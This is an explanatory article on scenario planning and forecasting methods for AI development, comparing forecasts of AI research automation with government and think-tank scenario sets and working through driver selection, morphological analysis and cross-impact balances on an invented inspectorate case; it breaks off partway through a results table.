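# Scenario methods for forecasting how AI develops

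## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Analysts write several accounts, called scenarios, of how things could unfold from stated starting conditions, and an organisation checks its plans against each one. A forecast states that something will happen, or how likely it is, precisely enough for someone to check later. The scenario method began in American military research in the 1950s, and oil companies took it up in the 1970s. In the 2020s governments, AI companies and research groups began applying it to artificial intelligence, usually alongside forecasts and sometimes in the same document.

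One example is the question of when AI systems could do most of the work of AI research. They already do part of it. *When AI builds itself*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. People at the company still mostly choose which problems to work on.

A forecaster gives a date and a range. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is an example, from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In it, Thomas Kwa starts from a 33-parameter model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and builds a simpler one with eight parameters. Kwa treats AI research as a collection of tasks, of which AI can do some fraction *f*. People do the rest, so human labour goes 1/(1 − *f*) times as far, which is twice as far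 when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times as far when it does 99%. Labour and computing power together produce more efficient software. Better software and more computing power then raise *f* along an S-shaped curve, which frees more labour. Kwa estimates that *f* was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026 and runs the model repeatedly with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs. The median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and most runs reach it in the early to mid 2030s. Kwa describes the inputs as educated guesses.

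The scenario answer to much the same question came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe four ways things could go and give no date for any of them:

- Explosion: AI takes over a growing share of the work, each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks give way soon after they appear. A productivity boost of perhaps 20% becomes tenfold, then a thousandfold.
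- Fizzle: AI takes over a growing share here too, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law, after a rule in computer science that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less once other parts set the pace: AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still have to think up research programmes or operate data centres, and progress moves at their speed.
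- Expanding pie: whenever AI takes over some tasks, further progress turns out to need new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, with people still at the centre of it.

Kwa's model also includes Amdahl's law, as the formula 1/(1 − *f*), but Kwa lets *f* keep rising, while in the workshop's slow world it stops. Anyone who accepts a date near 2032 has therefore set aside the fizzle and the version of Amdahl's law in which *f* stops rising, perhaps without noticing. Kwa says the result would fail under a deliberate slowdown, or if growth in computing power and staff tailed off around 2030 and the labs had no new architecture and nothing else useful to spend on. The workshop's four worlds make those assumptions explicit, but they don't indicate how soon each world might arrive or how likely it is.

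### The terms

A forecaster makes a trend forecast by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. Kwa's forecast is similar because it carries current growth rates forward through a small model. The other common terms are easiest to understand with examples.

| Term | Meaning | An example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver | A force that shapes the outcome | The supply of computing power, which grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 in the model from METR |
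| Critical uncertainty | A driver that matters greatly and whose future direction nobody knows | Whether AI will go on struggling with "messy" tasks, where success is hard to specify or measure; Toner and colleagues list this as a possible bottleneck |
| Chain of events | A dated sequence in which each event helps to bring about the next | An invented one: AI agents take over a company's coding in 2027, its next model arrives early in 2028, and a government restricts the release in 2029 |
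| Wildcard | An event that analysts judge unlikely within the period under study and that would change the outcome greatly | A sudden drop in the supply of computing power or electricity, which Anthropic cannot rule out |
| Feedback loop | A circle of causes in which a change comes back to strengthen itself (reinforcing) or weaken itself (balancing) | Reinforcing: better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Balancing: AI writes code faster than people can review it, and the backlog slows the work |
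| AI research automation | The use of AI systems to do the work of developing better AI systems | Claude writing most of Anthropic's code |
| Time horizon | The length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate | Four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 about two years later, at 50% success |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | The AI Futures Project's milestone for an AI system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies | An invented one: a system that chooses and runs experiments as well as a company's best researcher, in a fraction of the time, with thousands of copies at work |
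| Signpost | An observable sign, fixed in advance, that events are moving towards one scenario rather than another | Researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot do, which would favour the expanding pie |
| Self-affecting forecast | A forecast whose publication changes the chance that it comes true | Investors read that AI research will soon run itself, pay for more data centres and bring the date forward |

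Whether a scenario counts as a "wildcard" depends on who is judging. Anthropic includes a scenario in which AI progress stalls "for completeness" but considers it unlikely, while some experts at the Washington workshop expected a plateau.

### Where the method came from

In the 1950s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, wrote stories about the future as if people living in it were telling them. He adopted the word "scenario" for these stories, and later defined it with Anthony Wiener. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) paraphrases their definition as a hypothetical sequence of events that an analyst constructs to focus attention on causal processes and decision points. A scenario does not have to be likely to meet this definition. It is useful in Kahn's sense if it exposes a cause or a choice that planners had missed.

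The method's famous success came at Shell, whose planning group wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that ranged from oil-producing states restricting supply to no crisis at all. The usual projection at the time was "surprise-free", meaning that it assumed present trends would continue. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that sort. They had not predicted the war that preceded it, but their scenarios dealt with oil supply and producers' revenues, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, and that was enough to prepare them. Still, one company's experience is weak support for a method, and most of the evidence that scenarios help planners is anecdotal, much of it from Shell.

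Practitioners have since settled on some tests for scenarios. A scenario should be plausible, which means only that it can happen. It should be consistent. A story in which AI systems run all AI research while human researchers set the pace contradicts itself. It should also bear on the decision at hand and challenge what the organisation already expects. The scenarios in a set have to differ in structure, so three versions of steady progress at slightly different speeds would count as one scenario.

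### Three uses of the word

Government foresight teams usually produce sets of futures without probabilities, for testing policies. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, contains five and treats estimates of their likelihood as outside its scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, offers four, also without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that departments can test their own ideas against each future. Someone who read the most alarming of the five as a prediction would therefore be assuming that the government does not respond.

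AI 2027, a detailed story by the AI Futures Project, is a single best guess. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Eli Lifland says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. That detail makes the whole story much less likely to come true. If a story contains ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. The team can still compare real progress with the story, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace.

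A scenario can also describe a future its authors want, together with a path to it. While Kahn was at RAND, Gaston Berger was writing such scenarios in France to guide public policy. In AI, an OECD expert group set out desirable and undesirable futures and then looked for trajectories towards the good ones, according to an OECD meeting record (2024). The research group Convergence Analysis works with "theories of victory", accounts of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe from AI. Its criteria are that these accounts be plausible, guide action, and hold up over time. The last criterion is hard to meet because even a steady 1% chance of catastrophe each year leaves about a 63% chance over a century. Scenarios of this kind are meant to make a desired future more likely, so a critic has to show that the path does not lead there, not just that the future is unlikely.

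Forecasts can also depend on unstated conditions. The AI Futures Project clarified in its 2026 update that its forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, and others had not thought much about it.

### Should a scenario carry a probability?

The British paper leaves out likelihoods because it treats AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. According to the paper, such uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities". Hobbs and colleagues give the more modest reason that the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the rate of progress. There is also a practical worry that readers who see a probability on each scenario will look only at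 the most likely one.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), argues that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and should treat advanced AI the same way. It adds that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

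The forecasters reply that a decision implies probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in a world where AI research takes off. On expected cost alone, the safeguard is worth buying only if that world has a chance above 5%, so whichever way a ministry decides, it is acting as if the chance is above or below that threshold. Convergence Analysis, writing about scenarios, reaches the same conclusion. It says that ideally a strategy would work in every scenario, but most work only in some, so the planner has to judge which scenarios are likelier.

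Forecasters can still assign probabilities when a scenario branches. METR (2025) asked AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) how likely a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute would be if tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The median probability was 20.5% among the experts and 18% among the superforecasters. The test result is the signpost for this branch of the scenario, and the probabilities apply only to that branch.

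The forecasters are right on this narrow point, and the British report supports them. One of its key findings is that AI systems "will likely" operate even more autonomously by 2030, which is a probability in words. People using a set of scenarios without probabilities also have no obvious way to drop one that events have overtaken. One of the OECD paper's four scenarios, which use information up to October 2025, is a plateau at about the level of that time. That plateau did not happen, at least for software work. Sarma and colleagues cite a time horizon of nearly five hours from a METR evaluation in December 2025, and by June 2026 Anthropic was citing at least 16 hours for a newer model.

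The reply does not show that the numbers need to be precise or that they cover every possible future. The ministry only has to know whether the probability is above or below 5%. A future that nobody thought to list gets no probability, which is the stronger part of the British argument.

### Why AI is hard for either method

Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. Many questions about advanced AI have no similar past cases; for example, no earlier technology took over the research that produced it.

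The estimates also change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave in a large survey for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months. The Automated Coder is the point at which a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Ajeya Cotra of METR published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence the next month that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative. If a team spends a year on workshops and peer review, its scenario's starting point may be out of date by the time it is published.

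Experts looking at the same developments disagree widely. In spring 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about double the previous estimate. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put it at 60% or more. More evidence may not resolve such disagreements. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that a company will soon fix.

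AI already speeds up AI research, but estimates of how much vary widely. The median respondent in a March 2026 poll of Anthropic's research staff reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, which the company thinks is somewhat too high. A METR study of software developers found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thinks is too low. Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding is 2 times. Past data cannot show which estimate is closest. Kwa wanted to test the 2032 model against earlier years but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because there was hardly any automation to measure before 2025.

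## Choosing the question, the period and the drivers

Before writing any story, a scenario team names the decision that the scenarios should inform and sets the period they cover. It then lists the forces that could matter, ranks them by importance and uncertainty, and defines the few it keeps clearly enough that someone could later tell which way each one went. Even with much the same evidence about AI, three projects ended this process with different numbers of drivers: six, nine and one.

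### The decision and the period

The decision comes first because it determines which uncertainties the scenarios should cover. Britain's health department, for example, started with the six uncertainties that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026, but stopped treating one of them, AI capability, as uncertain. The department had to decide how the health system would use and govern advanced AI, so it assumed that advanced AI would exist. It kept three of the office's five scenarios, all with highly capable systems. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for an AI takeoff could not make the same assumption, because AI capability is the main thing it needs to explore.

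Few teams name a decision that narrowly. The British office wrote for every department. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote for policymakers in general and only later used its five scenarios to pick twenty policy options that perform well in all of them. A broad audience is understandable, but it leaves teams without a standard for ranking drivers, because a driver's importance depends on the decision being made.

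The period has to be long enough for the decision to take effect and short enough that the drivers still mean the same thing at the end. The British and OECD scenarios stop at 2030, while the Brussels centre's projections run to 2032. Scenarios can become outdated before their end date. The Government Office for Science wrote its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, and set the low end of the capability scale for 2030 at a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By June 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks by themselves, and the office had to raise the low end to systems that automate many digital tasks.

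### Three ways to shorten the list

A team usually ranks candidate drivers on a grid, scoring each for how much it would change the outcome and how unsure people are about its direction. Drivers that matter but seem fairly certain go into the background of every scenario. The scenarios vary only the critical uncertainties, which are the drivers that score high on both.

In 2023 the Government Office for Science assumed four developments in all its scenarios, including that the most advanced models would keep improving and that a few companies would stay at or near the front. Such shared assumptions keep the number of scenarios small, but if one of them is wrong, every scenario contains the error.

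The office identified 27 uncertain drivers through desk research and workshops, and grouped them into five clusters. Over 70 experts from industry, academia and government contributed to the work. Grouping leaves little out, but it makes the clusters broad and loose. "Level and distribution of use", for example, covered public sentiment, professional skills and misuse of AI, as well as how much people used it.

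The Government Office for Science split that cluster in 2026 after comments from peer reviewers. It made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. With a single scale for "use", two of the new scenarios would be hard to tell apart. In both, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and businesses adopt it widely. But in one, AI mostly assists workers and many new jobs appear, while in the other it replaces large numbers of workers. The office also moved limits on computing power and data from the ownership cluster to capability, which they affect more directly.

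The Centre for Future Generations filtered its list instead. It began with 25 candidates that could change major decisions about AI, then asked which were causally independent, meaning that each could vary without simply following from the others. It removed "upstream" drivers, which act mainly by pushing on something already on the list. A shortage of chips, for instance, makes automated AI research less likely, and the list already included automated research. It also removed "downstream" drivers, which are mostly results. Nine survived. (The published lists of kept and rejected drivers add up to 22, so three candidates have gone missing somewhere.)

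Hobbs and colleagues, writing for the OECD, vary only how fast AI capability advances. They describe each pace with nine indicators, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is human level. They also add variants, such as an AI that remains forgetful or one that works only in digital settings, and use trend curves to make the scenarios more concrete.

| Project | End of period | Drivers |
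| --- | --- | --- |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 2030 | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; geopolitical context |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 2030 | Capability; distribution and model access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | 2032 | Economically useful agents; automated AI research; guardrails against misuse; alignment that works beyond human-level AI; a narrow US lead over China; a clear front-runner; powerful open models; escalating US–China rivalry; a multilateral safety agreement |
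| Hobbs and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 | Pace of capability: stalls, slows, continues or accelerates |

The OECD's choice is the easiest to explain to a minister, and it suits a reader who only wants to know how capable AI might become, but it hides causes. Progress could slow because power stations come too late, investors lose patience or governments impose limits. The "progress slows" scenario would not distinguish between these causes, and a government would want to respond to each of them differently.

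### Causes and effects

The Centre for Future Generations in Brussels and the British Government Office for Science disagree about whether to treat job losses as a driver. The Centre dropped them because they depend largely on how autonomous AI systems become. The Office made them a separate driver, although its own tables show job displacement rising with capability, security and adoption. The Office also says in its glossary that the chosen uncertainties should be independent of one another.

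Mistaking an effect for a driver is probably the most common error at this stage. It makes a set look more varied than it is, because two scales that always move together describe only one uncertainty. A quick test is to hold the other drivers fixed and ask whether this one could still vary. Job losses partly pass, because even with the same AI in the same number of firms, the law, customers' preference for dealing with people, and the demand for cheaper services could all change how many workers lose their jobs. The British choice to include job losses is therefore defensible for a government that has to plan for unemployment, but the centre was right to drop them because it was studying how fast AI itself develops.

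The centre's own nine drivers are not fully independent either. It ruled out a US-China arms race without automated AI research because it thought governments would probably not escalate without that automation. The arms race is therefore partly an effect of the automation.

### Definitions that an observer could check

The centre treated each driver as an event that either happens or does not, and set a threshold for it. "Powerful open models", for example, means that anyone can obtain the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. A multilateral safety agreement must be binding and include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China. An observer could check either threshold from public records, as long as developers disclose how much computing they used.

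Even so, the capability that a numerical threshold represents can change over a long period. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, 10²⁷ operations in 2030 would achieve what took about 180 times as many in 2025, so a model below that threshold in 2030 could be far more capable than one above it five years earlier.

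Automated AI research is harder to check. The centre's threshold is AI agents that can speed up the entire research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone deploys them. Neither METR's study of developers nor Anthropic's staff poll measured the whole process, and their results differ so much that an observer could conclude that the threshold has been passed or is still far away, depending on which they chose.

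The guardrails threshold has a different flaw. Guardrails count as sufficient if they prevent misuse that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election. Misuse on that scale would prove them insufficient, but years without it might only mean that nobody competent had tried.

Some thresholds were already out of date when published. The centre finished its text in April 2025 but still listed the US presidential election of November 2024 among its upstream drivers. More seriously, one of its nine core drivers is a US lead over China of less than a year. According to the Government Office for Science, Chinese companies' openly available models had been close behind the most capable systems since January 2025. The lead could widen again, so the question was still worth asking, but the centre needed to set a date for measuring the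 gap. It also defines the narrow lead inconsistently, as less than one year in its list and at least one year in a later passage.

The British office scores its scenarios from 1 to 5 on each scale and describes only the two ends. This works better for messy outcomes, but two careful observers in 2030 could disagree about whether security deserved a 2 or a 3.

### Asking experts

Teams ask experts to list drivers, rank them and judge whether a scenario is plausible. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and anonymously. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually with the reasons behind the unusual ones, and the experts then revise their answers. The answers tend to settle after a few rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict someone famous, and sharing reasons lets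 one expert's knowledge change the others' answers.

Participants can drift towards the middle without having heard a better argument, so agreement at the end is easy to mistake for accuracy. The result also depends on who took part, and it leaves out any driver that nobody thought of. The rounds of scoring take months, and AI can change a lot in that time.

The Centre for Future Generations used parts of the Delphi method with a group of 20 experts, which excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and took part in structured sessions in November. Some of the discussion took place in online meetings, so it lacked Delphi's anonymity. The centre had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict. In response to the experts' comments, it added a second ending with a long, tense standoff. Some experts who had agreed to help could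 not take part fully, and the Chinese model DeepSeek was released too late for the structured feedback to cover it.

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, eight from universities and one from the British government's AI Security Institute. Most expected AI in 2030 to fall somewhere between the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, but all found a much wider range plausible. The standard questions covered what AI would be able to do, how much human help it would need and when it might surpass people, but not what governments or investors might do. It is therefore not surprising that the scenarios built on these interviews vary only in how fast AI capabilities advance.

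The three projects also draw on less independent opinion than their expert counts suggest. Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD paper, also contributed to the Brussels centre's scenarios and advised on the British set of 2026. A driver that appears in all three is therefore weaker evidence of its importance than it would be if the projects had no experts in common.

### Where the physical drivers stand

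Computing power is the driver with the best data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, reports in its *Data Insights* series that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

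A team has to say exactly which quantity it means. An Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 covers all available capacity, not just new sales. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. If a scenario says "computing growth slows to threefold", that would be slower than the first two rates but faster than the third.

**Chips.** Supply is concentrated, though how much depends on the measure. Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, according to the Government Office for Science. Its share of the world's AI computing power is a little over 60% in Epoch AI's data, which also count chips designed by Google and Amazon. The total computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced chips, so a blockade of the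 island would hit nearly every supplier at once.

**Energy.** Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, presumably because newer chips do more work per watt. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that power will begin to limit the growth of training runs around 2030. This timing is awkward for any scenario that ends in 2030, because the scenario may stop just as the constraint begins to take effect.

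**Investment.** The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment supplied almost 40% of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025 (cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, 2026). Investment may be the quickest of the physical drivers to reverse, since a company can cancel a chip order much faster than anyone can build a power station.

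### Leaving out the government's own response

The British scenarios leave out new UK policy because testing a policy against a scenario that already includes it would be circular. Still, the Government Office for Science admitted in its first set of scenarios that it is "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

Leaving out government intervention limits which futures the scenarios can include. The first set deliberately contained no largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would take government action. The omission also weakens other drivers. The 2026 paper says that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, particularly if it led to significant government intervention, but treats intervention as out of scope.

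Other governments do act in these scenarios. In the most extreme one, America's leading AI companies have merged into a partnership with the state, which controls access to the best systems. Leaving out a government's own response therefore distorts the scenarios less for Britain than it would for the United States, whose decisions directly affect the leading companies. Either country would do better to leave out only the policy it is testing and keep the reactions any government would probably have, such as emergency measures after a serious accident.

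### A worked example

The following sections use an invented case. A mid-sized country with no leading AI company must decide in early 2027 whether to set up an inspectorate for the AI systems that companies use in their own research. The inspectorate would take two years to staff and would be most useful if those systems were doing the research themselves. The question for the scenarios is therefore whether AI research will be automated by the end of 2030.

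The candidate drivers include chips, electricity, investment, research automation, government limits, public opinion and job losses. Chips, electricity and investment affect research mostly through the supply of computing power, so they can be combined into one driver. Public opinion has its effect largely through what governments do, so it can be included in government limits. Job losses would come too late to change the answer much. The three remaining drivers are computing power, research automation and government limits, each with two outcomes.

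| Driver | Outcomes | How an observer would tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing growth | Continues or stalls | It continues if the AI chips sold in 2030 have at least six times the total computing power of those sold in 2026, on Epoch AI's estimates |
| AI research | Automated or not | It is automated if, by 31 December 2030, an outside evaluator with access to company records finds that at least one company has reached the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone and would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI ones |
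| Government limits | Light or strict | They are strict if, on 31 December 2030, the US or China enforces a binding cap on the training or internal use of the most capable systems; duties to report or test count as light |

The sixfold threshold is a judgement. At the current pace of 2.5-fold a year, sales would grow about sixfold in two years and 39-fold in four, so "stalls" still includes quite a lot of growth. The research driver has early signs to watch but no clean measure. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month, which shows heavy use but not who chooses the experiments.

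The drivers include American and Chinese limits because the country cannot control them, but exclude the inspectorate because it is the policy being tested.

This list would fail the Brussels centre's standard, because computing growth influences automated research, and automated research is the question the scenarios are supposed to answer. Both stay on the list for practical reasons. Anyone can follow chip sales quarter by quarter, years before an evaluator could judge whether research has been automated, and the inspectorate's value depends on that judgment. More computing makes automation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because AI systems might still fail to choose good research problems.

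## Combining drivers into a small set of scenarios

Three drivers with two possible outcomes each can combine in eight ways. That is more scenarios than most officials will read, and each additional two-outcome driver doubles the number. Teams have four main ways to narrow the set to about five. They can build a grid from two drivers, list every combination and remove the impossible ones, score how strongly the drivers affect each other, or have a computer search for chains of events. Some researchers also use language models for parts of the work. All of these procedures involve some logic, though usually less than their tables and software make it seem.

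### The two-by-two grid

The team picks the two critical uncertainties it considers most important, draws them as crossing axes and writes one story for each corner. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise as an example. One axis is whether the oil cartel stays united, and the other is whether war breaks out in the region. War and a united cartel lead to an embargo, while peace and a divided cartel lead to continued growth. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't write stories for the other two corners, including the "surprise-free" one, in which the cartel stays united and the region stays at peace.

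For the inspectorate, the axes could be whether AI research is automated and how strict government limits are. The inspectors would have the most work in the scenario with automated research and light limits. With automated research and strict limits, they would share the work with American or Chinese regulators. In the two scenarios without automation, they would have little to inspect.

Anyone in a workshop can follow a two-by-two grid, a minister can remember its four corners, and nobody has to defend dropping a combination. But two drivers have to represent the whole future. *N-factorial scenarios*, a paper on scenario planning and systems theory, objects that even the more sophisticated designs often come down to two key factors. The inspectorate's grid leaves out computing power, so the corner with light limits and no automation could describe a shortage of chips, or AI systems that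 have plenty of chips but still choose poor research problems. A shortage might end within a year or two, which would be a reason to keep a small staff ready, while poor choices of research problems might persist much longer.

The choice of axes also affects how useful the grid is. Three drivers allow three different two-axis grids, and the nine drivers of the Centre for Future Generations would allow 36. Suppose the country's team chose computing growth and the automation of AI research instead. If automation depends heavily on chips, automated research with stalled computing is hard to believe, and so is rapid computing growth without automated research, which would leave the team with only two plausible scenarios out of four.

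### Listing every combination and striking some out

Morphological analysis lets a team keep more drivers. The team writes down the possible outcomes of each driver, lists every combination, and removes those that cannot happen. Instead of reading the whole list, it can compare outcomes two at a time and remove every combination containing a pair that cannot occur together. If each driver has two outcomes, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the list, and the team needs 40 comparisons for five drivers and 144 for nine.

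In 2023 the Government Office for Science gave each of its five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. It called this simplification "unrealistically binary". It then compared every outcome with every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted to help pick a diverse and interesting final set of five.

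The step from 32 to 13 could rest on very few judgements, even though it seems like the rigorous part. Four forbidden pairs are enough to produce that reduction if each pair shares an outcome with the next. The office's chapter on method does not list the pairs it rejected, so an outsider cannot tell which were contradictions and which only seemed unlikely. The vote still decided a lot, since there are 1,287 ways to choose five scenarios from 13.

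The Government Office for Science says it used the same method for the 2026 edition, but it gives no new count. Six uncertainties on five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, and the office published five. It generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more widely. It acknowledges that very capable AI might not be widely adopted, for legal or cultural reasons for example, but none of the five scenarios describes that future. A department worried about public services failing to adopt AI would have to write that scenario itself.

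The Centre for Future Generations published more of its reasoning. Its nine yes-or-no drivers give 512 combinations, and it listed four exclusions.

| What the centre struck out | Its reason | Combinations left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No automated research and no alignment method that works beyond human level | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable | 384 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a multilateral safety agreement | The two cannot both be true | 336 |
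| Powerful open models without large-scale misuse | Plausible, but less relevant to policy | 252 |
| A US–China arms race without automated research | Implausible | 210 |

Only the second exclusion is close to being logically necessary. If an American company is a year ahead of everyone, the US lead over China cannot be under a year. But the leading company could be Chinese, in which case the American lead would be negative and both conditions would hold. This exclusion alone would leave 448 combinations. The centre removed another 238 because it found them implausible or not useful enough.

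The third exclusion also contains a mistake. The centre says it dropped open models without misuse, but the setting printed beside that explanation (guardrails = 0) drops open models with insufficient guardrails, which it wanted to keep. The total is 210 either way, so checking the count would not reveal the mistake.

The first exclusion oddly rules out the world as it was in early 2025, when nobody had automated AI research or knew how to align systems beyond human level. Of the 210 combinations left, 42 have no automated research, and all 42 include a working alignment method. The centre published a plateau scenario, so it presumably meant that alignment would not matter in such a world, not that someone would have solved it. Merging the cases with and without a working alignment method would have been safer than deleting one of them.

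The exclusions also raise the share of combinations with automated research, from half of the original 512 to 80% of the remaining 210 (168). The share rose because the team found worlds with automation more interesting, not because anyone had found evidence that automation was more likely, so the number of surviving combinations doesn't measure probability.

The centre grouped the 210 combinations into about ten. It asked which worlds a policymaker would need to see and whether changing a further driver would alter the decision. Its typical arms race, for instance, has automated research, a marginal US lead and no treaty. Twelve of the 210 combinations have these features and an escalating rivalry, and the centre treated them as one story unless a difference, such as the availability of open models, seemed important enough to separate them. It published five scenarios with two endings each.

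The exercise is still not arbitrary. Because the centre published its exclusions, readers can spot the missing Chinese front-runner and restore any combinations they think should have been kept. But the method guarantees only that a team considered each pair of outcomes, and the final set of scenarios still depends mostly on what the team found plausible and relevant.

All eight combinations of the inspectorate's drivers are logically possible. Even stalled computing and automated research can occur together. For example, research could become automated in 2028, and a war over Taiwan could then cut chip sales. A government could also impose a cap in 2030 because research had already become automated. To narrow the eight combinations down, the inspectorate has to judge how strongly the drivers affect each other.

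### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balance analysis is a way of recording judgments about how drivers affect one another. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and published the standard account in 2006. Experts score how strongly each outcome of each driver promotes or hinders each outcome of every other driver, usually from −3 to +3. The scores can come from published research, experts or experienced estimation, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*.

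To test a combination, the analyst adds up all the scores acting on each outcome. The combination survives if every driver is in the outcome with the highest total, with ties allowed. In symbols, let *C*ᵢⱼ(*a*, *b*) be the push from outcome *a* of driver *i* towards outcome *b* of driver *j*, and let *z*ᵢ be the outcome of driver *i* in the combination. The combination survives if, for every driver *j* and every alternative outcome *b*,

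Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ(*z*ᵢ, *b*).

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates the rule with five people who influence each other's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or stay indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two satisfy the rule. In one, all five are indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. The best reason to use the method is that it reveals indirect effects like this, which are hard to see by comparing pairs.

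The inspectorate's three drivers need only four numbers, which are invented. Each push towards one outcome counts equally against the opposite outcome, so +2 towards continued growth is also −2 towards a stall.

| Outcome | Push towards continued computing growth | Push towards automated research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing growth continues | | +2 |
| Computing growth stalls | | −2 |
| AI research automated | +1 | |
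| AI research not automated | −1 | |
| Light government limits | +2 | +1 |
| Strict government limits | −2 | −1 |

Nothing in this version acts on the limits, so either kind is allowed. A matrix in which governments react to automation would need another score.

In the next table, a positive total favours continued growth or automated research, and a negative total favours a stall or no automation.

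| Computing growth | AI research | Limits | Total push on computing | Total push on research | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continues | Automated | Light | +3 | +3 | Survives |
| Continues | Automated | Strict | −1 | +1 | Fails on computing |
| Continues | Not automated | Light | +1 | +3 | Fails on research |
| Continues | Not automated | Strict | −3 | +1 | Fails on both |
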